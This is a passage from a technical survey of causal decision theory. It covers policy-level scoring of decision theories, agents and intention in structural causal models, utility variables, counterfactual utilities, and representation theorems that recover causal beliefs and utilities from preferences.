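Sjölander scores a theory by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker got everyone to follow it, perhaps through education or regulation. In the smoking example, causal decision theory scores −4, because everyone smokes, and evidential decision theory scores −14, because everyone abstains. For more general results, Sjölander assumes that each agent's subjective model is correct about the quantity her theory uses, and that a theory affects utility only through the acts it leads to. Under these assumptions, Sjölander proves that causal decision theory scores at least as well as any theory that leads everyone to the same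 act, including evidential decision theory, and that no theory scores better than personal decision theory.

Suppose that 60% of people are better off smoking and 40% are better off abstaining, with a utility of 1 for the better act and 0 for the worse one. Under causal decision theory everyone smokes and the average utility is 0.6, while under personal decision theory each person takes the act that is better for them and the average is 1.

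It is not very surprising that personal decision theory is optimal, because an agent with a correct subjective model of her own context has no uncertainty left. A smoker with such a model would know in advance whether she was going to get cancer. She would be like Cheryl in the case where Cheryl takes the tablet exactly when she would otherwise get a migraine. Sjölander suspects that some earlier authors interpreted causal decision theory as a theory about an individual's own utility. If they did, personal decision theory without the perfect foresight may be close to what they meant.

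In Newcomb's problem, a decision theory can also affect utility through the prediction, because the predictor may detect which theory the agent follows from her eye movements, body language or neural activity. Sjölander therefore adds an arrow from the theory to the prediction. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing prediction when everyone follows causal instead of evidential decision theory. If the predictor is accurate enough for evidential decision theorists to one-box, causal decision theory scores higher only when Δ is less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which is 0.001 for the prizes above.

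If Δ = 0.98, with the probability rising from 0.01 to 0.99, evidential decision theory scores $990,000 and causal decision theory scores $11,000. If the predictor relies only on age, sex and education, which the policy does not change, Δ is zero and causal decision theory scores $1,000 higher. Sjölander adds that a theory that randomises may do better than either. If the predictor expects two-boxing only from people who are more likely than not to do it, someone who takes both boxes 49% of the time will average $1,000,490.

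A causal decision theorist can accept all of this. The score shows which theory it would be best to instil in people before the predictor examines them. Someone already facing the boxes still gets $1,000 more by taking both. So Sjölander's framework makes the disagreement precise, but we can use it to decide between the theories only if we agree that the policy-maker's question is the right one.

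### Putting the agent inside the model

Structural causal influence models represent the agent's decision as a variable but, unlike the other endogenous variables, give it no equation. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define such a model as an acyclic graph with a set of structural equations and a probability distribution over independent exogenous variables. The endogenous variables are divided into chance, decision and utility variables. As in influence diagrams, arrows into the decision are information links, and the agent chooses a rule, called a policy, to maximise the expected sum of the utility variables. Adding the policy turns the model into an ordinary structural causal model.

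In this framework, the decision variable has no equation for a choice to replace. Suppose S is the decision in the smoking example. If there is no information link from L to S, every policy makes smoking independent of the lesion, and smoking is worth −4 against −14 for abstaining. If there is a link, the agent knows whether she has the lesion, and smoking is again better by 10. The framework cannot represent a lesion that influences her decision without her seeing it, the possibility that caused the dispute.

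Ward and colleagues use these models to define intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of her act if another act would have been just as good for her, had it also been guaranteed to cause that outcome. For example, Alice intends to make her plants grow when she waters them, because she would not bother if they were going to grow anyway. The causal model can represent either the world or the agent's beliefs about it, and this choice can change which outcomes count as intended. In one of their examples, Louis is on his way to kill his uncle when he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's own model, the pedestrian and his uncle are different people, so he did not intend to kill his uncle in this way.

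Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, keep the agent out of the original model. In their main example, the temperature of a room depends on the weather and a heater, and the model has no arrow between the weather and the heater. The data show the heater running whenever the weather is bad, which the model cannot explain but a person who turns on the heater when she is cold can. Compagno and Zennaro list seven requirements for representing such a person, and argue that earlier approaches fail some of them:

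| Requirement | What it means | Where putting the agent fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal grounding | The model without the agent can be tested separately | Exogenous variables, endogenous variables, time-based models |
| State-awareness | Behaviour depends on a state in the model | Exogenous variables |
| Goal-directedness | Behaviour aims at a state in the model | Exogenous variables |
| Explaining data | The agent accounts for otherwise unexplained correlations | Exogenous variables |
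| Discriminating intentions | Intended effects are distinguishable from other effects | Exogenous variables |
| Acyclicity | The graph contains no cycles | Endogenous variables |
| No time dimension | Data without dates are sufficient | Time-based models |

The criticism about cycles applies to a model with one arrow from the heater to the temperature and another from the temperature back to the heater. It does not apply to Ward and colleagues' models, which are acyclic by definition. In those models, the agent could respond only to the weather or to an earlier temperature.

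Compagno and Zennaro's alternative, an intentional intervention, uses two copies of the causal model in the same context. The first copy omits the agent and gives the value y that some effect of X would have had without her. In the second copy, the agent sets X to f(y), where f is her rule. This is the same calculation as for one of Halpern and Piermont's conditional actions, such as "if the room would be cold then turn the heater on, else turn it off". The agent needs similar foresight, which Compagno and Zennaro justify by assuming that she knows the true causal graph and acts much faster than the exogenous variables change. The weather is then the same when she turns on the heater as when she felt cold.

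Intentional interventions complicate premise 1 of the original argument. The agent's rule has replaced the heater's equation, but someone who sees the heater running can still infer that the weather is bad. An intervention carries no information about its surroundings if the agent chooses the value without responding to them, but in most everyday actions the agent does respond to them.

Compagno and Zennaro simulated the heater with 10,000 samples. Without the agent, good weather and a running heater were independent, each with probability one half, and the temperature was the sum of the two variables plus a tiny amount of noise. The agent turned the heater on if the temperature would have been below 0.5, and off otherwise. A statistical test detected the resulting dependence between the heater and the weather. But in a quarter of cases, the weather is bad and the heater would have been on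 without the agent. The room would have been warm, so the agent turns the heater off and the room gets cold. To avoid this, the rule would also have to depend on whether the heater was already going to be on.

An investigator can detect agents in this way only if she trusts the original model. A sensor that turned on the heater in bad weather could produce the same correlation, and the investigator should then add the missing arrow to the model. The method also fails if the agent sets every value exactly as the system would have set it without intervention.

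Finding out what an agent wants requires further experiments. Compagno and Zennaro consider smoking, which causes both pleasure and tar deposits in the lungs. If people smoke only for pleasure, changing how much pleasure smoking gives them should affect whether they do it, but preventing the tar deposits should not.

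## Utility defined over the values of variables

Cheryl can use her causal model to work out how likely a migraine is after she eats a banana, but not whether the banana is worth it. Halpern and colleagues represent her utility with the variable UTIL, which has a structural equation like any other endogenous variable. Suppose UTIL = B − 10H, so a banana adds 1 and a migraine subtracts 10. On a day when she eats a banana and gets a migraine, UTIL is −9.

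The one-shot utility of an action a is the expected value of UTIL in the current period if the agent takes a:

UTIL(a, μ) = Σ_M Σ_u UTIL(M^a, u) π(u) μ(M)

Here M^a is the model M after the intervention in a, and μ(M) is the agent's current probability that M is the true model. The one-shot utility is the average value of UTIL after the intervention, with each pair of a model and a context weighted by the product of their probabilities. The same π applies to every model because Halpern and colleagues assume that the agent knows how likely each context is.

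Suppose that Cheryl is unsure whether the original model or the rival one, where bananas cause the shortage, is true.

| Action | Original model | Rival model | Each model has probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat a banana (B←1) | −1.60 | −5.54 | −3.57 |
| Refuse one (B←0) | −2.60 | −1.22 | −1.91 |

Eating the banana has the higher one-shot utility only if Cheryl assigns the original model a probability above about 0.81. Below that, she might still eat one to learn which model is right, but one-shot utility leaves out the value of learning.

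### What follows from giving utility an equation

Because UTIL has an equation, that equation can differ between models. In Halpern and colleagues' example with a number from 0 to 99, the models differ only in this equation. Choosing r is more likely to give a utility of 1 in one model, and choosing l is more likely to do so in another, so the agent is unsure only about which choice is better. Cheryl would be in a similar position if she had never tasted a banana. She might split her probability between UTIL = B − 10H and UTIL = −B − 10H, and find out which is true by eating one.

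An agent can also know what she wants but be wrong about how to get it. Halpern and colleagues describe a governor in colonial India who considers paying a bounty for dead cobras. His utility is −2 times the level of the snake population, minus 1 if there is a bounty and local people hunt snakes. He expects the bounty to lower the snake level from 1 to 0, which would raise his utility from −2 to −1. But people start breeding snakes to collect the money, the level rises to 2, and his utility falls to −5.

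The governor's equation includes the cost of the bounty. The definitions require costs to enter this way, because an action affects one-shot utility only through the values that result from its intervention. Two ways of setting the same variables to the same values therefore have the same utility, even if one is much harder. For example, Cheryl's utility is the same whether she eats a banana out of habit or has to force herself, since B = 1 in both cases. If the effort matters, the modeller needs a variable for it, like T for the blood test, and the action has to set that variable too.

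It also follows that the set A of available actions must exclude setting UTIL itself. UTIL is endogenous, so UTIL←1 is a well-defined intervention. It would give Cheryl her highest possible utility in every context of every model, with or without a migraine, so no other action could do better in this period or any later one.

UTIL can also be a cause. Cheryl's utility could affect whether she whistles on the way to work, as long as whistling does not affect her utility, since an effect in both directions would create a cycle. Observing UTIL can reveal the values of its causes. If UTIL = B − 10H, each of its four possible values (−10, −9, 0 and 1) corresponds to one combination of B and H.

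### Complete assignments and Savage's states

Halpern and Piermont use a utility function that gives a number to each complete assignment of values to variables, rather than a UTIL variable. They use a single causal model whose equations the decision-maker does not doubt, so the expected utility of an action is an average over contexts only.

We can translate this into the newer framework by giving UTIL the same equation in every model that the agent considers possible. She may then be unsure what an act will bring about, but she knows how much she would like each outcome. The reverse translation fails if the equation for UTIL differs between models. An exogenous variable would not capture Cheryl's ignorance of her own tastes, because every day brings a new context. Her tastes would vary at random, and she could learn nothing from one banana about how much she would like the next. She can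 learn an equation because it stays the same from day to day.

Both versions depart from Leonard Savage's framework in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage separated states of the world, which have probabilities, from outcomes, which have utilities. An act assigns an outcome to each state. For someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, the states might be rain and no rain, and the outcomes might be getting wet, staying dry, and staying dry while carrying an umbrella.

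Halpern and Piermont instead define both probability and utility on the values of variables. They think this suits decisions where the agent cares directly about the effects of the intervention, such as a government's choice of policy. One can still recover Savage's framework by treating contexts as states and complete assignments as outcomes. The equations then make each action a function from states to outcomes. For example, B←1 maps each of Cheryl's eight contexts to a complete assignment. For Halpern and colleagues' agent, a state has to be a pair of a model and a context, so her uncertainty includes the causal laws.

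The match with Savage is imperfect because a complete assignment includes the context, so no outcome can occur in two different contexts. Savage's theory relies on constant acts, which have the same outcome in every state, but none exist here unless only one context is possible. An agent's utility can also depend on the context. For example, Cheryl might mind a migraine more when the weather is good. This is realistic, but it makes it harder to distinguish her beliefs from her utilities by observing her choices.

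### Whether causal beliefs should constrain utility

So far, UTIL's equation can combine the other variables in any way. Decision theorists usually accept this because they regard preferences as a matter of taste, which can't be argued about. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, argues that causal beliefs should often limit which utilities depend on which. For example, a person values taking a headache pill more when her head hurts because she believes that the pill relieves headaches. If she discovers that the pill does nothing, her headache should no longer affect how much she values taking it.

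Vassend assigns utilities to sets of variables, not only to complete assignments, and defines the value of x given y as a difference:

u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y)

If symptom relief and a long hospital stay together have utility 6, and the long stay alone has utility −2, then relief given the long stay has utility 6 − (−2) = 8. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, and Vassend proves that, under mild conditions, conditional utility must be a difference of this kind to stay consistent when the scale changes.

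A variable's children are the variables it directly affects in the causal graph. The proposed condition is that, once we hold the children's values fixed, the variable's conditional value should not depend on any other variable, except perhaps its own direct or indirect causes. Vassend says that the children "screen off" the non-ancestors. This reverses the causal Markov condition for probability, under which a variable's direct causes screen off everything that is not one of its effects. For example, in Cheryl's original model, once we know D, B gives no further information about H.

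In Vassend's main example, a doctor is considering an antibiotic that affects the patient's symptoms and may cause an adverse reaction. The symptoms and the reaction affect her length of stay and her welfare. A separate risk factor makes the reaction more likely. The doctor may reasonably value giving the antibiotic less if the patient has the risk factor. But if we hold fixed whether her symptoms improve and whether she has a reaction, the risk factor should make no further difference to that value. If researchers then find that the risk factor does not cause the reaction, it should make no difference even when we don't hold those outcomes fixed.

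The condition applies only to graphs that are value sufficient, meaning they include every shared effect of any two of their variables. If the modeller left out the adverse reaction, the risk factor would still matter to the value of the antibiotic, but no path in the graph would connect them. Vassend thinks people assume value sufficiency in all their decisions. For example, someone on medication sees no reason to avoid orange juice until she learns that the two interact to cause a nasty side effect.

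Vassend derives the condition from three premises:

- A variable's more distant effects do not change its conditional value once its children are fixed, because all its influence passes through them.
- An intervention leaves utilities unchanged in any part of the graph that it leaves unchanged.
- The value of an intervention, given all its effects, does not depend on anything else. This premise comes from causal decision theory.

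If the condition holds, total utility is a sum with one term for each variable:

u(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Σ u(Xᵢ | children of Xᵢ)

One can build this sum backwards, starting with the variables that have no effects and adding terms at each step back to their causes. If the variables form a single chain of states over time, and each state's own contribution does not depend on the next state, each step adds one state's reward to the value of all the states after it. This is the form of the Bellman recursion, the standard method for planning over many periods. Vassend's version contains no probabilities or choices, though one can add probabilities by taking expectations.

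The sum also makes utilities easier to find out and revise. With 20 yes-or-no variables that each have at most three children, specifying the utility takes at most 320 numbers, compared with about a million if every combination needs its own. Adding an omitted side effect requires only a new term for it and changes to the terms of its direct causes.

Vassend answers the objection about taste partly with the headache pill example and partly by arguing that the condition is less restrictive than it seems. The condition allows a person to care about how a state of affairs came about, since a variable's causes are not screened off. It also does not apply to convictions that cannot be variables in a causal graph, such as the belief that utilitarianism is true.

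The pill example is weaker evidence than it looks. In Halpern and colleagues' framework, discovering that the pill does nothing lowers the one-shot utility of taking it during a headache, while UTIL's equation stays the same. The change in causal beliefs fully explains the case without any limit on tastes. Vassend's condition concerns conditional rather than expected utilities, so a real test would be a patient who dislikes antibiotics more because she has the risk factor, even assuming she will have no reaction. If the graph omits some shared effect, such as anxiety, Vassend can add it. Otherwise, the patient's utilities violate the condition, and someone who thinks tastes are beyond argument will see nothing wrong with them. The case against her then rests on the three premises, and she could reject the third.

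The condition also does little if UTIL is already in the graph. Any two variables in UTIL's equation have UTIL as a shared effect, so the condition does not restrict how the equation combines them. It restricts the equation only if one applies it to the other variables first and then constructs UTIL from the result. Vassend gives a procedure for this in influence diagrams. In the antibiotic example, total utility is the sum of four parts, for symptom relief, adverse reaction, length of stay and welfare. The antibiotic has no part of its own because it matters only through its effects. All of this assumes a single known graph, and Vassend leaves uncertainty about the graph to future work.

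### Caring about what would have happened otherwise

Some people care about what would have happened if they had acted differently. A doctor may think it worse to kill a patient with a new drug than to withhold the drug from a patient it would have saved. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of utility. A standard utility, u(d; y_d), depends on the chosen option d and its outcome. A counterfactual utility, ũ(d; y₀, y₁), also depends on the outcome the other option would have had.

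Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, object that counterfactual utilities can recommend absurd choices. Suppose a player has to spin and fire one of two guns, each loaded with one bullet. The usual gun has six chambers and the alternative has seven. To express the principle "first do no harm", let switching guns be worth 0.5 if it saves the player's life and −1 if it kills her. If the two spins are independent, the possibilities are:

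| Six-chamber gun | Seven-chamber gun | Probability | Utility of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | Lives | 30/42 | 0 |
| Dies | Dies | 1/42 | 0 |
| Dies | Lives | 6/42 | 0.5 |
| Lives | Dies | 5/42 | −1 |

The expected utility of switching is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21. The player should therefore keep the six-chamber gun, even though switching would raise her chance of survival from 5/6 to 6/7. Gelman and Mikhaeil trace the problem to the dependence on unrealised outcomes, which violates John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 axioms for expected utility.

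Their remedy is to treat each gun's outcome as random and calculate the chance of survival before applying the asymmetry. Switching then has a positive value, 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84. But they do not think the asymmetry is always wrong. Suppose one snakebite antidote fails in people with a certain genetic condition, who make up a sixth of the population, and another fails in people with an unrelated condition, who make up a seventh. The probabilities are the same as for the guns, but switching antidotes would kill particular people whom the first would have saved, and a doctor might reasonably give those deaths extra weight.

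Koch and colleagues reply that counterfactual utilities do satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if we describe the results fully enough. The axioms require that a person can compare any two prospects, that her preferences are transitive, that mixing two prospects with the same third one does not change which she prefers, and that small enough changes in probability do not reverse a strict preference. Koch and colleagues apply these axioms to prospects that specify the chosen option and the outcomes of every option, chosen or not. A person's preferences over these prospects satisfy the axioms if and only if she acts as if she maximises the expected value of some counterfactual utility. If we add an axiom that unrealised outcomes are irrelevant, the counterfactual utility reduces to a standard one.

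This shows that the player's preferences are consistent, but not that they are sensible. Koch and colleagues argue that which preferences are sensible depends on the setting. They apply the same numbers to a judge who can release a defendant or impose cash bail. Bail would prevent a new arrest in about 14% of cases and cause one in about 12%. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it could reasonably choose release.

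Counterfactual utilities can also describe regret. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979 that most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. No standard utility for money fits both choices, because the second pair divides the chances of winning in the first by four. Koch and colleagues show that a utility that weights regret more heavily than an equal amount of rejoicing can fit both.

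An example from Koch and colleagues shows that preferences can be consistent on the larger space and still lose a person money. Option a gives a score of 2, 4 or 9, option b gives 1, 6 or 8, and option c gives 3, 5 or 7, with each option's three scores equally likely. Someone who wants only to beat the alternative will choose a over b, b over c, and c over a, with a 5/9 chance of success each time. Koch and colleagues deny that this violates transitivity, because choosing a when the alternative was b is a different prospect from choosing a when the alternative was c. But a person who will pay a little for each of these swaps can end up back at the option she started with, with less money. She can avoid this by ranking all three options together.

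Koch and colleagues also criticise the remedy of calculating survival probabilities first. The original rule covers only life and death, coded as 1 and 0. Many formulas give the same results for those two values but different results for the probabilities in between, and one natural formula gives −1/21 again.

### What the data can show

The result of −1/21 depends on the assumption that the two outcomes are independent. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, defends an assumption of this kind for models that include every relevant cause but still leave some outcomes to chance. Researchers studying medical treatments often don't know all the causes, and they can't check the assumption directly because each patient receives only one treatment.

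Suppose trials show survival rates of 5/6 for an old drug and 6/7 for a new one. Let q be the proportion of patients who would survive on the old drug but die on the new one. The new drug must save a proportion q + 1/42 who would otherwise die, so the expected utility of switching is 0.5(q + 1/42) − q, or 1/84 − q/2. The trials are compatible with any q from 0 to 1/7, so the expected utility can be anything from 1/84 to −5/84. Researchers can compare treatments by their worst cases within such a range, but this is cautious and may not produce a recommendation.

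The problem disappears for additive utilities, which have a separate term for each option's outcome:

ũ(d; y₀, y₁) = u₀(d; y₀) + u₁(d; y₁)

The expected value then depends only on how common each outcome is under each treatment, which randomised trials can measure. Koch and Imai had already proved that no other form of utility can be estimated in every population. Koch and colleagues add the corresponding axiom, that the person does not care how the outcomes of different options are correlated.

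Additivity rules out the asymmetry that started the dispute. If a utility is additive, the values of switching in the two rows of the roulette table where the outcomes match must have the same sum as the values in the two rows where they differ. The first sum is zero, so saving a life and taking one must have equal and opposite values. With two options, every additive utility recommends the same choices as some standard utility. Additive utilities can express more than standard ones when there are three or more options. For example, a doctor could value one treatment less if a third treatment would have worked.

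UTIL can also represent a counterfactual utility, because its equation can include exogenous variables. Suppose two exogenous variables represent whether each gun would fire its bullet. UTIL can then be 0.5 if the player switches and only the six-chamber gun would have killed her, −1 if she switches and only the seven-chamber gun would have, and 0 otherwise. But if she always observes UTIL, she can infer from a utility of 0.5 that the other gun would have killed her. In most real cases, nobody gets this information. For example, a doctor whose patient survives on a new drug does not find out whether the old one would have been enough. For counterfactual utilities, it is therefore no longer reasonable to assume that the agent always observes her own utility.

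## Recovering the causal model and the utility from choices

So far, we have taken Cheryl's causal model and utilities as given and worked out which actions she should prefer. Decision theorists also work in the other direction, asking whether a person's preferences alone are enough to work out what she believes and wants. A representation theorem gives conditions under which preferences fit some combination of beliefs and utilities. Joyce (2009), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, considers a decision theory incomplete without one. Preferences between actions are a natural place to start because, as Bjorndahl and Halpern point out in *Language-based Decisions* (2021), they are arguably the part of these theories closest to what we can observe.

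### What indifference reveals

Suppose that one morning Cheryl would neither eat a banana nor get a migraine if nobody intervened. We want to know whether she thinks eating a banana that morning would give her a migraine. Let her utility be B − 10H. We offer her three actions: eat a banana, eat one and have H set to 0, or eat one and have H set to 1. Nobody can set a migraine directly, but she can still say which action she would prefer.

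| What Cheryl believes | Eat | Eat, with H set to 0 | Eat, with H set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The banana would cause a migraine | −9 | 1 | −9 |
| The banana would have no effect | 1 | 1 | −9 |

Adding H←1 makes no difference to her if she expects a migraine, and adding H←0 makes no difference if she expects none. Her indifference therefore shows which value of H she expects.

Halpern and Piermont, in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, the published version of *Subjective Causality*, turn this test into a definition. Let a be a complete assignment, and let "if a then F" mean performing F if a describes how things would be without intervention, and otherwise doing nothing. Then

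[Y←y] ⇝ₐ Z = z

means that the person is indifferent between "if a then (Y←y, Z←z)" and "if a then Y←y". In situation a, she acts as if setting Y to y would make Z equal z.

The test can also show that an effect depends on the context. In Halpern and Piermont's main example, the Federal Reserve chooses between a high and a low interest rate. A high rate keeps inflation low, but it also lowers employment unless the economy is growing fast. High employment adds 2 to the Fed's utility, and high inflation subtracts 1. When growth is high, a high rate gives a utility of 2, and also setting employment to high adds nothing. When growth is low, a high rate gives a utility of 0, and also setting employment to high raises it to 2. An analyst who knew these preferences could infer that the Fed expects high rates to reduce employment only when growth is low.

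### Five axioms

Let F ≿ G mean that the person likes action F at least as much as G, and let F(a) be the intervention that F selects in situation a. A complete assignment a is null if she is indifferent between "if a then F" and "if a then G" for all F and G, as she would be if she were certain that a would not occur. Halpern and Piermont's axioms are:

1. **Cancellation.** Take two lists of actions, F₁, …, Fₙ and G₁, …, Gₙ. Suppose that for every a, the interventions F₁(a), …, Fₙ(a) are the same as G₁(a), …, Gₙ(a), counting repeats but ignoring order. If Fᵢ ≿ Gᵢ for every i < n, then Gₙ ≿ Fₙ.
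2. **Model Uniqueness.** For each context u, at most one complete assignment that contains u is non-null.
3. **Definiteness.** For every a, every intervention Y←y and every endogenous X outside Y, there is some x such that [Y←y] ⇝ₐ X = x.
4. **Centeredness.** If y and x are the values of Y and X in a, then [Y←y] ⇝ₐ X = x.
5. **Recursivity.** The relation "affects" contains no cycles. Y affects X if, for some a, z, y and x, and some set Z of other endogenous variables, exactly one of [Z←z] ⇝ₐ X = x and [Z←z, Y←y] ⇝ₐ X = x holds.

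Cancellation includes more familiar principles, such as transitivity. If the first list is F, G, J and the second is G, J, F, cancellation implies that F ≿ J whenever F ≿ G and G ≿ J. It also prevents a preference between two actions from depending on what they have in common. Suppose Cheryl prefers "if the weather is good then eat a banana, else take a tablet" to "if the weather is good then refuse a banana, else take a tablet". She must still prefer the action of eating the banana in good weather if both actions end with "else do nothing" instead.

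The other four axioms concern causation and resemble the axioms for causal models that Halpern gave in 2000. Definiteness fails for someone who thinks that chance still affects what happens after the context has settled everything else. Centeredness requires that setting variables to the values they would have had anyway changes nothing. Cheryl would violate it if she disliked being made to eat a banana she was about to eat. The modeller can represent this dislike by adding a variable for compulsion, as with the effort of forcing down a banana.

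No one could check these axioms exhaustively. Cheryl's six variables allow 64 complete assignments and 27 interventions, so there are 27⁶⁴, or about 4 × 10⁹¹, ways to choose an intervention for each assignment. Many of them involve setting a migraine directly, or knowing about a migraine before deciding whether to prevent it. An experimenter could only ask about a small selection of hypothetical choices and trust that the answers match what the person would actually do.

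### The representation theorem

Halpern and Piermont's first theorem states that preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if they fit some causal model M, probability distribution p over contexts, and utility function v on complete assignments. Fitting means that, for all actions F and G,

F ≿ G if and only if Σ_u v(F, M, u) p(u) ≥ Σ_u v(G, M, u) p(u)

where v(F, M, u) is the utility of the complete assignment that results from F in model M and context u. Halpern and Piermont call a person with such preferences causally sophisticated. Her causal model doesn't have to be true. Someone who carries a lucky charm can be causally sophisticated, as long as all her preferences fit the belief that it works.

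The proof uses an older account of counterfactuals by David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker. On their account, "if Y were y, then Z would be z" is true if Z = z in the closest possible world where Y = y. Halpern and Piermont treat complete assignments as worlds, and argue as follows:

1. Recursivity allows us to put the variables in an order, with exogenous variables first, so that no variable comes before one that affects it.
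2. One assignment is closer to a than another if it agrees with a for longer as we go through this order. If both depart from a at the same variable, we look at the first variable on which they differ from each other. The closer assignment is the one that has the value the person expects there, according to the indifference test. A fixed rule breaks ties.
3. It follows that she is indifferent between setting Y to y and setting every endogenous variable to its value in the closest assignment where Y = y.
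4. Bjorndahl and Halpern had already proved that this property, together with Cancellation, yields probabilities and utilities on a model made of closest worlds.
5. This model can then be converted into structural equations, one variable at a time. Because of Model Uniqueness, each probability belongs to a single context.

For example, suppose again that Cheryl would have neither a banana nor a migraine, but expects a banana to cause a migraine. Two assignments have B = 1 in that context, one with a migraine (H = 1) and one without (H = 0). They first differ at H, and she is indifferent to adding H←1 after B←1, so the assignment with the migraine is closer.

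This argument shows that the axioms are sufficient for the representation, but they are not all necessary, because a person with an acyclic causal model may still violate Recursivity. Suppose a reading lamp and some music are both off, and neither affects the other. A person wants to read in silence, so her utility is 1 if the lamp is on and the music is off, and 0 otherwise. She doesn't mind if someone turns on the music while the lamp is off, but she does mind if the lamp is on. By the definition in the fifth axiom, the lamp therefore affects the music. The music also affects the lamp, because she is indifferent to turning on the lamp only while the music is playing. The two variables form a cycle, even though she maximises expected utility in a model with no causal arrows between them. The indifference test cannot distinguish a person who expects a variable to have a certain value from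 one who doesn't care what value it has.

### Different models that fit the same preferences

Such ties can also prevent an analyst from identifying the causal model. Suppose Cheryl never takes a pill that would cause a headache in one model and a stomach ache in another. Let P = 1 if she takes it and P = 0 if she doesn't, and let Z be 0 for no symptom, 1 for a headache and 2 for a stomach ache. The equation for P is P = 0 in both models, but Z = P in the first and Z = 2P in the second. If she dislikes the two symptoms equally, each action has the same utility in both models, so the analyst can't infer from her preferences which model she believes.

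The ambiguity is harmless while her tastes stay the same. If she later started to mind stomach aches more than headaches, the best action could differ between the two models, and we could not predict her choice from her old preferences.

To exclude such cases, Halpern and Piermont strengthen the third axiom to Strong Definiteness, which requires that for each non-null a, exactly one value x satisfies [Y←y] ⇝ₐ X = x. Cheryl violates it, because after P←1 she is indifferent both to adding Z←1 and to adding Z←2. Their second theorem states that Strong Definiteness holds if and only if the model is identified, meaning that all models that fit the agent's preferences agree about the result of every intervention in every context to which the agent gives some weight.

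The paper's example of two indistinguishable models is flawed. The equations are X = U and X = 2U, the person is certain U = 0, and she values X = 1 and X = 2 equally. The models differ only when U = 1, and the theorem does not cover contexts she has ruled out. If she thought U = 1 was possible, her preferences would distinguish the models, because she would object to "if X = 1 then X←0" in the first model but not in the second, where X is never 1.

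The published proof of the second theorem shows that Strong Definiteness is sufficient. The part presented as the converse proves only the contrapositive of the same implication, and the condition is not always necessary. Suppose the only endogenous variable is Cheryl's breakfast, which will be a banana today. She likes apples just as much, and prefers either to skipping breakfast. Strong Definiteness fails because she is indifferent to replacing the banana with an apple. But she dislikes the action "if breakfast would be a banana then skip it", and is indifferent to "if breakfast would be an apple then skip it". These preferences show that she expects a banana, so the model is still identified.

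Even when preferences identify the model, they may not reveal the probabilities, because v can depend on the context. Suppose Cheryl thinks good and bad weather are equally likely, and she would gain 10 from a walk in either. She would have the same preferences if she gave good weather a probability of 0.8, and gained 6.25 from a walk in good weather and 25 from a walk in bad weather. Her preferences depend only on the product of probability and utility, which is 5 for each kind of weather in both cases. An analyst can separate probability from utility only with a further assumption, such as that she enjoys walks equally in all weather.

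### When the person is unsure of the model

Halpern and colleagues describe the theorem as a foundation for their framework and say it shows that an agent's utility function and current beliefs can be elicited from her behaviour. This goes beyond what Halpern and Piermont proved. The decision-maker in the theorem is certain of one causal model, while Halpern and colleagues' agent assigns probabilities to many. The actions in the theorem also have no observed variables, so it does not cover an agent who acts partly to learn something.

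Halpern and Piermont acknowledge the first of these limits and suggest getting around it in the same way as with the wiring of Billie's sprinkler. If the Fed is unsure whether interest rates affect inflation, we can add an exogenous variable U\* and write

inflation = 1 − (interest rate × U\*)

where each variable is 0 or 1. A high rate prevents high inflation if U\* = 1 and has no effect if U\* = 0. The Fed is then unsure only about the context, so the theorem applies.

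This method works for a single decision if the analyst knows which laws the Fed considers possible. The analyst also needs to know the Fed's preferences between actions such as "if rates affect inflation then raise them", which the Fed could not carry out without knowing whether they do. Over many periods, the method doesn't match Halpern and colleagues' framework, in which each period has a new context but the true model stays the same. Halpern and Piermont say the method may be unsuitable where the set of variables is fixed beforehand.

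They conjecture that their axioms without Model Uniqueness would allow for uncertainty about the model. Dropping that axiom would not be enough in some simple cases. Suppose Cheryl has not taken a pill, and thinks there is a 50% chance that it causes headaches and a 50% chance that it does nothing. A headache is worth −10 to her. The two models agree about what happens if she does nothing, so Model Uniqueness holds. But she values taking the pill at −5, taking it while someone prevents the headache at 0, and taking it while someone guarantees the headache at −10. She is therefore not indifferent to adding either intervention. This violates Definiteness, so a general theorem would have to weaken that axiom too.

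Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making*, allow for uncertainty about the model from the start. Their decision-maker chooses the value of one variable, and ranks each choice a by

Σ_c v(c) Σ_g P_g(c | do(a)) P(g)

where c ranges over consequences, g over candidate causal graphs with their probabilities, and P_g(c | do(a)) is the probability of c in g after setting the variable to a. The rule averages the interventional probabilities over the graphs, much as one-shot utility averages over models. To derive it, Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues add to Savage's axioms the disputed assumption that choosing means intervening on a variable in the true model.

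Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues prove that some distribution over graphs fits the preferences, but there may be many such distributions. Suppose Cheryl gives probability 0.5 to each of her two original models, one where bananas are harmless and one where they cause the shortage. Her probability of a migraine is then about 0.46 if she eats a banana and 0.19 if she refuses. Someone certain of a single model with these two probabilities would make exactly the same choices about bananas. Their choices could differ only after they saw some results, which could change Cheryl's mind about the model but not the other person's.

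A full representation theorem for Halpern and colleagues' agent would therefore probably need preferences over sequences of actions. Halpern and Piermont leave sequences to future work, and expect causal models and closest-world models to treat them differently. The order in which an agent sets Y and Z doesn't matter in a causal model, but it can matter in a closest-world model, because moving to a new world can change which worlds are closest.

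### Bets and datasets

Other theorists use different kinds of choice as evidence. In *Causality* (Schenone 2017), the decision-maker first chooses a policy, which sets some variables and leaves the rest to nature, and then bets on their values. For example, after learning that a Mr Kane chose to go to college, an econometrician named Alex might bet that Kane will earn more than $100,000 a year. Alex might not make the same bet after forcing Kane to go, since only Kane's own choice is evidence of his ability.

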